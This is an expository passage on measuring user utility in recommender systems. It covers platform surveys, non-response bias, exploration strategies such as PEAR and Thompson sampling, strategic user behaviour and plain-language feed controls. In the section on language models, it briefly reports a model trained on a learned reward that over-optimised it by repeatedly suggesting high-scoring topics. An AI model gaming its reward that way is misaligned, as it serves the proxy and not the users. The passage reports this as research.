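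They are still answers to the question the model was trained on. Ben, the user who is drawn to gossip videos but gets more from documentaries, might well say that gossip matches his interests. Meta's survey can correct a system that has misunderstood a person's interests, but it wasn't designed to detect interests the person would rather not indulge. The rise in engagement doesn't show which kind of interest the system is serving.

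### Asking whether people will come back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, asked people right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they put two other questions to separate samples: Meta's question about interests (58,872 answers) and "Was this video worth your time?" (76,263 answers).

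Bakhshi and colleagues first checked that the new answers weren't just another measure of engagement. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it was below 0.15 between the answers and every engagement signal. They take this as substantial independence, which it may be, but a value below 0.15 still leaves room for a moderate correlation. For two normally distributed quantities, a mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the base of the logarithm. Low dependence also doesn't show that the answers measure utility, since random answers wouldn't depend on engagement at all.

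The more important test was whether the answers helped predict who would use the platform the next day. The starting model used each person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
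|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With "matches interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It improved AUC most for people with little history, but it improved accuracy more across all users than in that group.

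Five percentage points is a lot to learn from one answer about one video. A single video can hardly determine whether somebody opens the app tomorrow, so the answer probably depends a good deal on how attached the person is to the app, with attached people both saying they will return and doing so. That would also explain the larger AUC gain for users whose attachment the system hadn't yet observed. Attachment predicts return well but doesn't help rank the videos in one person's feed, because it is the same for all of them.

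The live test is consistent with this. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict how any user would answer about any video, leaving out neutral answers because they made it less accurate. Videos whose predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 got a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to the shortfall, and the rest kept their scores. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (± 0.026%), or three extra sessions for every 10,000. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%.

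The effects on complaints were much larger, with reports of content falling by 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The survey therefore seems to have done more to remove videos people objected to than to give them reasons to return. The test tracked behaviour and content quality but not survey answers, and Bakhshi and colleagues say it can't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

### Return and worth are different targets

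Naturally, asking people whether they will return predicts return better than asking them about something else, so the table does not show that "worth your time" is a bad question. If utility means considered approval, the answers about worth are closer to it, and their failure to predict return is a reason to be cautious about using return as the measure of success. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) makes the same point about retention in general.

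The two targets overlap. When Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers by topic, the answers about returning and those about worth had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was higher (0.69) for topics such as learning and do-it-yourself, and lower (0.51) for topics such as celebrities, technology and fashion, where the answers about returning followed interest more closely than worth. Ranking by intent to return would therefore differ most from ranking by worth on this second group of topics, and temptation is a plausible reason for the difference.

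Wording matters for a simpler reason too. The workshop paper gives the example of a user who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony, and might care about the ceremony, the singer or the dress. A well-chosen question can separate these, but each question a platform adds has a cost. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) writes the expected number of ratings as

N = T × Q × α

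where T is the number of people who see the questionnaire, Q is the number of items each has to rate, and α is the share who complete it. Longer questionnaires and finer scales lower α. If 20% of 10,000 people would rate two items but only 3% would rate ten, the short version yields 4,000 ratings and the long one 3,000. The short version also hears from 2,000 people instead of 300.

### Errors that pass through the model

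Models fitted to users' answers still rely mostly on behavioural data. Meta's interest model takes the main ranking model's predictions as its inputs, and Bakhshi and colleagues' model uses similar inputs plus information about the content. If the inputs are wrong, the predicted answer will be wrong too. For example, a model might predict satisfaction as 0.2 plus half the predicted chance of finishing the video. If the main model estimates that chance at 0.8 for an unfamiliar kind of video when it is really 0.4, predicted satisfaction would be 0.6 instead of 0.4. Training on answers reduces this problem only for kinds of video that appear often enough among the answers.

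Even with perfect inputs, the model could not tell Ann from Ben, because both choose gossip 73% of the time, although only Ann prefers it. If half of the people with this record say that gossip is worth their time, the model will predict 50% for both of them, which is correct on average but wrong for each. Ben's own answers could reveal the difference, but at Kuaishou's rate he would take years to give even a few dozen. As with shrinkage, the estimates improve for groups long before they improve for unusual members of those groups.

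Kuaishou's engineers worried instead that billions of clicks can outweigh a few thousand answers when one model learns from both. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small, separate set of parameters on the answers. The main model can use what these parameters have learned, but training on behaviour can't change them. A further training step pushes the main ranking to put videos that users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

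In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent, and a seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.04%. The gains were small, but they came on top of a strong system, and users' answers and behaviour moved in the same direction.

Li and colleagues validated the questionnaire by checking that satisfied users also behaved more favourably towards the video than they usually did. Bakhshi and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that their survey was valuable because it had little to do with behaviour. Both can be partly right, because answers must have some connection with behaviour to be predictable from it, but would be unnecessary if they matched it perfectly.

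Companies that have such answers tend to judge everything else by them. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses Kuaishou's questionnaire as an approximate ground truth, and measures the bias in behavioural signals by how far a ranking based on them departs from the answers. That is probably the best standard available, but using it means treating any bias in the answers as correct.

### The people who don't answer

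The clearest figures on who answers surveys come from customer support. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a language model to estimate satisfaction from the transcripts of 8,880 support sessions. The 537 sessions with a survey response averaged 3.62, and the 8,343 without one averaged 2.91. A company that relied only on the sessions with responses would have overestimated average satisfaction by about 0.67. These figures depend on how accurately the model estimated satisfaction. People may also answer a question under a video for other reasons, so in a feed, those who answer could be less satisfied than those who don't.

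Yu and colleagues worked on the problem at TikTok, where surveys ask whether users liked a video or found it inappropriate. They trained a second model to predict, from information about the user and the video, whether a user who sees a survey will submit it. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. They then weighted each answer in inverse proportion to that probability, the same weighting that corrects ratings.

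The weighted model predicted answers better on all three of TikTok's surveys. Among the quarter of respondents whom the submission model rated least likely to answer, AUC on the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Some average predictions for this group were still poor, such as those for complaints about sexual content, which went from 74% too low to 46% too low. In a live test, the share of survey answers reporting a video as inappropriate fell by 3.5%, and the share complaining of sexual content fell by 1.4%. After weighting for non-response, the fall in sexual-content complaints was 3.9%, but the weights came from the same submission model used in training, so this isn't an independent check.

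All of these tests use only people who answered. The reluctant users who happened to respond stand in for similar users who didn't. If people who seldom respond do so mainly when a video upsets them, giving their answers more weight overstates dissatisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues' correction has the same limit. They weighted respondents to match other users in age, region, activity and time on the platform, but people who match on all of these can still have different opinions.

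Lafférs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, try to correct for nonresponse that depends on the opinion being measured. They use people's ratings of the interview as a sign of how willing those people were to take part. In a large American election survey, the correction was far larger for life satisfaction than for another outcome, so a platform can't work out one correction and apply it to all its questions. That survey also got answers from more than a third of its sample, whereas Kuaishou gets them from less than 2%.

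The way a platform asks can introduce further gaps. Kuaishou shows its question only after seven seconds or half of the video, so that people have seen enough to judge. It therefore gets no answers from people who leave at once, and they probably include many of the least satisfied. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by asking at random, whether or not the person had skipped the video.

Some respondents tap any answer to dismiss the question. If a fifth of respondents choose at random between "yes" and "no", a true complaint rate of 10% shows up as 18%. The videos stay in the same order, but the differences between their complaint rates shrink. Yu and colleagues leave random answers to future work.

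### What does a 4 mean?

Even careful ratings need interpretation because they are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, recall that Xavier Amatriain criticised the field in 2011 for averaging ratings as though the steps were equal, and argue that little has changed since.

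Averaging ratings assumes that each step on the scale adds the same utility, and this assumption can change which item ranks higher. Suppose one video gets two 3s and another gets a 2 and a 5. The second has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. But if the ratings from 1 to 5 correspond to utilities of 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8, the first video has an average utility of 6 and the second 4.5. The ratings alone can't show which scale is right, because both keep the answers in the same order.

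Converting each answer to a yes or a no, as Meta does, avoids the assumption about steps but makes the result depend on the cut-off. If only answers of 4 and above count as a yes, the first video scores 0% and the second 50%. If 3 also counts, the first scores 100% and the second stays at 50%. Leaving out neutral answers, as Bakhshi and colleagues did, would remove the first video from the data.

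People also use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, propose asking which of two items a person prefers. They cite earlier studies in which people made such judgements faster than ratings, and in which the judgements were about 20% more stable over time. Their model gives each item a positive score θ for each user, and the probability that the user prefers item i to item j is

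θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

An item with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 1 three times out of four. This is the earlier choice model in another notation, with V equal to the logarithm of θ.

There are far too many pairs of items to ask a user about them all, so Boroomand and Wright choose the question whose answer should most improve the recommendation. For example, a system might be sure that film A is worth 3 to a user, while film B has a 40% chance of being worth 5 and a 60% chance of being worth 1. B's expected value is 2.6, so the system recommends A. If it asks the user to compare the films, there is a 40% chance that it will switch to B and gain 2, so the question is worth 0.8. Asking about two films that are both certain to be worth less than 3 is worth nothing, even if the system doesn't know which is better. Boroomand and Wright report more accurate results from less data in tests on film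 recommendations and university admissions.

The calculation assumes that people can judge a film they haven't seen, and comparing two videos takes more effort than tapping a button under the one that is playing. Some users will volunteer much more information than either method collects, in their own words, as "What happens when users and their tastes respond to the system?" describes. Comparisons, like choices, show only which option someone prefers. Someone who prefers one gossip video to another may think that neither was worth watching, and the platform won't find out unless it also lets them say so.

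## Can a system learn more by showing users things it is unsure about?

A platform can show people an unfamiliar kind of video and record what they do, instead of asking them about it. Exploration means showing items whose value to the user is uncertain in order to learn it. Many of these items turn out worse than the safe choices they replaced, and the data collected is usually still behavioural. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar make a theoretical case that exploration can still help users a great deal.

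### Popular items and niche items

In their model, a user visits repeatedly and the system recommends two items each time. The user picks one or takes an outside option, such as closing the app. Everyone likes popular items moderately, while a small minority values niche items very highly. The system knows roughly how large the minority is but not who belongs to it.

Users choose by the random utility model described earlier, and they always pick what they value most at that moment, so impulse plays no part. If the outside option has a value of 0 and the two items have values V₁ and V₂, then on each visit

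engagement = (e^V₁ + e^V₂)/(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

Engagement is the probability that the user picks one of the two items. Utility is the average value of whatever the user picks, including the random part. With two popular items worth 1 each, engagement is 2e/(1 + 2e) = 0.845 and utility is ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86.

For a single user whose tastes the system knows, engagement and utility never conflict. Engagement equals 1 − e^(−utility), so the pair of items that maximizes one also maximizes the other. They can conflict when the system has to choose for users it can't tell apart, because engagement can't rise above 1 but utility has no upper limit. For example, a niche item might have a utility of 1,000 for one user in 1,000 and −1 for everyone else.

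| Items shown | Majority: engagement | Majority: utility | Minority: engagement | Minority: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 0.845 | 1.86 | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 0.755 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Replacing one of two popular items with a niche one raises average utility by about 29% and lowers average engagement by about 10.6%. The minority's large gain hardly affects engagement, because a click on something a user loves counts the same as a click on something slightly better than closing the app. Even if minority users always clicked, the mixed pair would increase engagement on a single visit only if those users made up more than about 37% of all users. A platform that maximises clicks therefore shows everyone popular items and never finds out who would have preferred something else.

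### Starting with one of each

The alternative that Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose, a policy called PEAR, starts by showing a mix of popular and niche items. After each visit, it updates b, the probability that the user belongs to the minority, using Bayes' rule:

new b = b × P(choice | minority) / [b × P(choice | minority) + (1 − b) × P(choice | majority)]

In the example, minority users almost always pick the niche item, and majority users pick it 9% of the time. The first niche choice raises b from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the next three raise it to 11%, 58% and 94%. Any other choice reduces b almost to zero, and the system then shows the user only popular items. Majority users therefore see niche items on about 1.1 visits on average.

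How much this costs depends on the discount factor, which is how much the platform values each visit relative to the one before. At 0, only the first visit counts. At 0.99, all visits together count as much as 100 first visits. The paper compares PEAR with always showing popular items:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

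The example accounts for both rows if the minority is very small and values niche items in proportion to its rarity. The first row is the one-visit comparison above. In the second, the 10.6% loss applies to about 1.1 visits out of the equivalent of 100, so the overall loss is 0.12%. Majority users soon return to a utility of 1.86, while the minority's gain continues and adds about 1 to the average utility, an increase of nearly 54% before subtracting the loss from learning.

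Exploration reduces engagement so little because the system shows two items at once, so someone who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one. If both items were niche, the majority's engagement on the first visit would fall to 0.42.

A platform that optimizes only for clicks might also explore if it gives enough weight to future clicks, since it would keep getting the minority's extra clicks over many visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploring in the example yields more discounted clicks than always showing popular items only if the minority exceeds about 0.6% of users.

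### How much depends on the assumptions?

The main theorem assumes that the platform knows the size of the minority and what each kind of item is worth to each kind of user. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar also ran simulations in which the system had to learn utilities. Optimising for engagement again lost users a lot of utility, and mixing in niche items did better.

The gain depends heavily on how much the minority values niche items. Suppose niche items have a utility of 3 for 10% of users and −1 for the rest. Showing the mixed pair to everyone lowers average utility by 15% on the first visit. Once the system knows which users are in the minority, their utility rises from 1.86 to 3.17, but average utility rises by only 7%. This is far less than 53%, but still a worthwhile improvement over many visits.

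Choices alone would reveal little about which case a platform was in. A user who values niche items at 10 and one who values them at 1,000 both pick them almost every time. PEAR never measures utility, and assumes that people who keep choosing niche items gain a great deal from them. That may often be true, but a platform would need other evidence, such as survey answers, to check it.

A real catalogue also has far more than one niche. If each niche takes 1.1 visits to test, testing 200 takes about 220 visits, and those visits account for almost 90% of the discounted total. So a large platform can't test every niche on every user. It has to guess which niches are promising for a user, and also learn from other people's responses.

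### Choosing what to try

Many methods for making these guesses come from research on bandit problems, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. One approach ranks items by an upper confidence bound:

score = posterior mean + α × posterior standard deviation

This is pessimistic scoring with the sign reversed. With α = 1, the three items in the earlier table of click rates would score 51%, 50% and 40%, so the item with only two showings would rank first instead of last. If users then ignored it, its mean and bonus would both shrink, and it would drop down the list.

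Thompson sampling draws a random value for each item from its posterior distribution and shows the item with the highest value. Items the system has a lot of data on get almost the same value every time, while uncertain ones occasionally get a value high enough to be shown, which lets the system learn more about them.

Either method would have tried the niche genre that shrinkage kept hidden. The genre started with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while popular items had a utility of 1. Thompson sampling would choose the genre 16% of the time at first, and an upper confidence bound with α = 2 would choose it immediately. With that bound, a user whose true taste is 2 would gain 1 in utility on every later showing. But if the user's feedback averaged 0, the system would have to show the genre 12 times before its score fell to that of the popular items, and the user would lose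 12 in utility over those showings.

### What live experiments have found

An ordinary A/B test, which gives half the users a new system and compares them with the rest, can easily miss the value of exploration. The benefits may take months to appear, and because both groups share a catalogue, a good video found through one group's exploration also benefits the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, prevented this spillover on a Google short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own share of the catalogue.

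One group's feed reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to reach high thresholds of positive responses in this group than in the group without reserved slots. The increase was 48% at 10,000 responses and 54% at 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as modest successes.

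Su and colleagues then hid random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger one. The more videos they hid, the fewer people used the platform each day and had a satisfying interaction, with satisfaction predicted by a model of survey answers. This is only indirect evidence that exploration improves satisfaction. Hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, which users may miss more than they would welcome an equal number of new finds.

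In another, more direct test, they used Thompson sampling for six weeks to rank videos by the chance that the user would complete them. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. In a separate experiment, they trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that didn't, then used both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring system's data, and its advantage grew over three months.

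Pinterest reports a similar pattern from a long-running comparison in *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Some users see only content from before the experiment began. Others also get new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount at random so that both groups have a selection of the same size. The new content caused short-term losses, but later gains in retention outweighed them. Part of that gain may come from freshness, since a catalogue frozen at one date would become stale however well the system had explored it.

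Pinterest also found that it could avoid some exploration by correcting its models. Because the models relied on each item's record of past engagement, they tended to underestimate new items, which had no such record. Engineers randomly hid parts of the record during training, which made the models depend more on the content itself. Together with other changes since 2024, this increased showings of new content by 350%. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that more accurate predictions reduce the need for deliberate exploration.

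Choosing the audience more carefully can also reduce the number of showings needed. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) added a filter for new videos on a large short-video platform. It withholds a video from a user if the user's predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. For example, if about 40% of viewers have liked a video, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the filter withholds it from anyone whose predicted chance is below 30%. Exploratory showings fell by 20%, but the number of videos the platform could recommend grew by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

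### Language models as a source of guesses

Recent systems use language models to suggest interests that a user's history doesn't contain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first trained such a model directly on a reward learned from user feedback. The model was soon repeatedly suggesting high-scoring topics such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys", another case of over-optimising a proxy. The researchers then used two models. One proposes several times as many new interests as the platform needs, and the other, trained on how users responded to earlier proposals, picks the best. In live tests, this combination showed a higher share of unfamiliar topics than the platform's other methods, and users responded more positively to its videos.

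The effect on a whole platform can be tiny. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested a language model that writes a short description of each user's interests and adds related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time on a Google video platform rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Videos from the new interests were shown 41% less often than videos from familiar ones, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers conclude that the ranking model is poor at surfacing unfamiliar content. They may be right, but a strict ranking model shows only the most promising unfamiliar videos, so users may have been less likely to watch the ones it left out.

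*NEXT* (2026) reports larger gains from a model that reasons about what a viewer might want to see next. On a short-video platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51%, though both figures measure only behaviour.

### Learning the wrong thing from clicks

PEAR works because users in the model choose what they value. Ben gets more from documentaries but usually picks gossip, so every click on an exploratory gossip video would count as evidence that he had found his niche. A system that explores widely and learns only from clicks may become very good at finding whatever tempts each user.

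A large short-video platform ran a campaign between 1 and 5 a.m. that boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to get some rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared randomly chosen users who received the boost with users who didn't. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

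Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they would watch it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then chose more related videos for these users. Luo and colleagues think the system corrected a mistaken estimate of what these users wanted.

If utility means enjoyment at the time, the correction may have helped. But someone who watches celebrity videos at three in the morning and regrets it the next day would have produced the same data. For that user, exploration reduced the estimation error but left them worse off, because predicting behaviour more accurately increased the harm from the proxy error. The platform had intended to reduce late-night use, but its recommender could not learn that goal from viewing data.

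A platform could also get better feedback on exploration by asking users about exploratory videos more often than about others, then using the answers to decide which new interests to keep. Su and colleagues judged their results partly by predicted survey answers, but their Thompson sampling learned from whether people finished a video. Learning from survey answers would slow exploration, because so few people give them.

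### Who bears the cost?

The people who see exploratory items are often not the ones who benefit. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of seeing exploratory videos separately from the effect of using a model trained on the resulting data. In a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service, exploratory videos made up about 6% of what some users saw, while other users saw none. Within each group, some users got recommendations from a model that learned from the exploration data, and the rest from an otherwise identical model that did not. The table compares three of the four resulting groups with the fourth, which got neither the exploratory videos nor the model trained on that data. A strong connection means that a user engaged repeatedly with the same creator.

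| What users received | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

Among users who got only the exploratory videos, those videos earned about 9% less engagement than the ones they replaced, assuming the rest of the feed was unaffected. Users who got only the better model benefited from other people's exploration. For those who got both, the better model appears to have made up for the lost engagement, and they formed more connections. A platform that explores on only a small share of its users would therefore be showing them less engaging videos to improve recommendations for everyone else.

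In PEAR, majority users are the ones who lose utility from exploration. Each loses about 0.5 in total, which is small over a hundred visits. But for someone who tries the app five times and leaves, the 1.1 exploratory visits are more than a fifth of the total. A system knows least about new users, so they may get the most exploration, and they may also have the least time to benefit from it.

The benefits also differ between users. In the test of generated interest descriptions, most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from casual users. With the pair of language models, users who were more active took up more new interests, perhaps because most of the training feedback came from them. A system that learns from its most active users may explore well only for people like them.

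*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) examines how to divide the losses from exploration fairly among groups. One of its examples is a medical trial that adjusts treatments as results arrive. Researchers can compare each patient group's results with the best that group could have had, and so see which group lost the most to exploration. A recommender could in principle do the same for new and established users, or for people with common and unusual tastes, but it would need a measure of utility that it doesn't have.

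Giving everyone the same amount of exploration wouldn't necessarily be fair either. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) used music and film data to look for the point where more exploration stops improving each user's recommendations, and found that users' tolerance for exploration varies. The study compared existing recommendation models instead of experimentally changing the amount of exploration, so it can't establish where any user's limit lies. A platform could let people set the amount themselves, or reduce it for anyone who keeps rejecting unfamiliar items. Reducing it would spare those users some bad recommendations, but it would also end the search too early for someone whose niche the system hadn't reached yet.

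## What happens when users and their tastes respond to the system?

The methods described so far treat a click as evidence, reliable or not, of a utility that the system does not affect. But people who know that a feed learns from them may click to change what it shows, and many platforms now let them describe what they want in words. Their tastes may also shift in response to the feed, in which case there is no single latent utility for the estimate to match.

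### Clicking with the next recommendation in mind

Someone who enjoys a cat video may skip it to avoid a week of cat video recommendations. The skip lowers the system's estimate for something the user likes. In the first section's notation, the skip changes m but not u, so the proxy error now depends on what users believe about the algorithm.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this in three stages. The platform fixes a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations. A new user, who knows the rule, watches or skips a few trial videos. The platform then applies the rule and keeps recommending one kind of video. The platform and its users have the same goal in this model, so any harm comes from the platform misjudging what users want.

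Their main example has three kinds of video. Nearly everyone likes mainstream videos, while majority videos appeal only to the majority and niche videos only to a minority. Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of niche videos and no majority videos. Watching a video they like is worth 1, and the later stage is worth 2 times the share of recommended videos they like. The trial shows one video on average, and each video is equally likely to be of any kind. The platform then recommends niche videos to anyone who watched a niche video or nothing in the trial, and majority videos to everyone else.

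| What the minority user does in the trial | Value of the trial | Chance of niche videos later | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches whatever they like | 0.6 | 81% | 2.05 |
| Skips every mainstream video | 0.3 | 100% | 2.10 |

Skipping makes the user only slightly better off. The platform assumes the records reflect what users like, so it infers that the minority dislikes mainstream videos. If it had ignored the records and recommended mainstream videos to everybody, this user would have had no reason to skip any and would have received a utility of 2.4.

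Haupt and colleagues also expect minority users to watch niche videos they dislike, to strengthen the signal. Under the rule above this doesn't help them, because a user who skips mainstream videos gets niche ones anyway. It would help if the platform assumed that a user with an empty record belonged to the majority. They prove that when there are two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members stopped. When the others exaggerate, the platform expects extreme behaviour from the whole group, so it fails to recognise members with more moderate records.

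One remedy is for the platform to promise not to learn from mainstream videos. Minority users could then watch them freely, but the platform would have less evidence for telling the groups apart. The platform could also give minority users more weight in training, at the risk of misclassifying more majority users.

### An experiment with a music player

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they did something to shape their feed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people actually do this. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the results for 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

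The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player played random songs throughout, so any differences came from what participants believed.

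People told that likes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations also added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls, and it shortened the time spent on each song by almost a fifth. People seem to have sacrificed some of their listening to sample more songs and teach the system.

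The effect of promising people recommendations is better evidence of strategy than the effect of telling them that likes matter, because telling them may simply remind them to use the button. If people were using the button strategically, this information should have had more effect on those expecting recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. They point out, however, that people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing, even though the listening-time instructions didn't mention the buttons.

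After the experiment, about 47% of participants described using similar tactics on their own apps, such as private browsing or separate accounts for different moods. This figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the results varied widely across ten runs.

Such tactics complicate comparisons between recommenders. If a new recommender gets more likes, users may prefer its choices, or they may be pressing "like" more often to change what it recommends. The experiment didn't measure whether the tactics work, since nobody's behaviour affected the songs they heard.

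### How far ahead must a user look?

Ben, who gets 3 from documentaries and 1 from gossip videos, has a harder task, since in Shirali's model he can steer his feed only by refusing gossip outright. If Ben refuses a gossip video, he loses 1. If the refusal convinces the platform, he gains 2 on every later video. Suppose he values each video at γ times the one before it. Refusing is then worthwhile if

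γ/(1 − γ) × (3 − 1) > 1

Writing d for the value of a documentary and g for the value of gossip, this rearranges to

1/(1 − γ) > d/(d − g)

The left side is Ben's horizon, roughly the number of videos he takes into account. He needs a horizon of more than 1.5. If gossip were worth 2.5 to him, he would need more than 6. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative. He then loses little on each video, but a user who never steers keeps losing that amount.

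The condition applies to people whose group is too small to change what the platform shows by default. A button for expressing disinterest makes their task easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. With c for that effort and L for the length of a documentary session divided by the length of a gossip session, the required horizon falls to

(d − gL + c)/(d − g)

If gossip is worth 2.5 and holds Ben twice as long as documentaries do, L is 0.5. With c = 0.25, he needs a horizon of 4 instead of 6. The button lets him show what he wants while still watching some gossip, but he must refuse at least half of it. Otherwise gossip would bring in more viewing time than documentaries, and a platform that maximises engagement would keep showing it even though it knew what he valued.

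Shirali assumes the platform already knows how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal can be enough. A real system might need many refusals, which would make steering a greater burden on users than these figures suggest.

### Rating on behalf of other people

Some users try to change other people's feeds. Of 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others would see. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

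The paper's model, in which a recommender can lose a minority's tastes entirely, also shows how such a campaign could help. Low-rank models, such as matrix factorisation, keep the strongest patterns in a table of ratings and discard the rest. Suppose 90 people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while 10 people do the reverse. The two patterns have strengths of √90, about 9.5, and √10, about 3.2. If the system has only enough data to keep patterns stronger than 4, it discards the second. It then scores both books zero for the ten niche readers and recommends the popular one by default.

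Now suppose 30 of the 90 rate the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.6, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the ten people who want it. The 30 still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have recommended it to them as well.

The researchers tried this on reading histories from Goodreads, using a small language model as the recommender. They altered the histories of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, adding to each history one of ten niche books, plus older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who wanted the niche books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The test shows that the method can work, but not that existing campaigns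 do, because no real campaign could expect 80% of readers to join. Fake accounts could also use the method. A platform could get a similar benefit without false ratings by giving niche users more weight in training, which worked in an experiment described earlier.

### Telling the system in words

People would have less need for these tactics if they could say what they wanted. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls for Facebook that let them do so. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) adds that recommendations can change within the same session, and that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals.

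In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a system behind similar controls on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests such as "painting". The system discards proposals supported by too few of the user's past actions, then shows the user some of the rest as a list to edit. It stores the edits separately from its own inferences, and the edits take priority until the user changes them.

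When 393 users checked 7,261 of the listed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had watched without being interested in it, and another 29% had been temporary. In these cases, the system had recorded the users' behaviour correctly but was wrong about what they wanted.

When a user adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, raises their scores and reserves some of the top places for them. On average, users got a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Removing all three steps in a randomised test lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so the recommender would have supplied many of the videos anyway, but far from all.

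Unwanted topics are harder to remove. Guo and colleagues report that, compared with the earlier filter, an extra step that also pushes down similar videos made suppressed interests 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day and 24.0% less likely after 28 days. These relative figures don't show how often unwanted topics still get through.

Users responded to the videos they had asked for in two different ways:

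| Response | Videos matching a stated interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | – |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | – |

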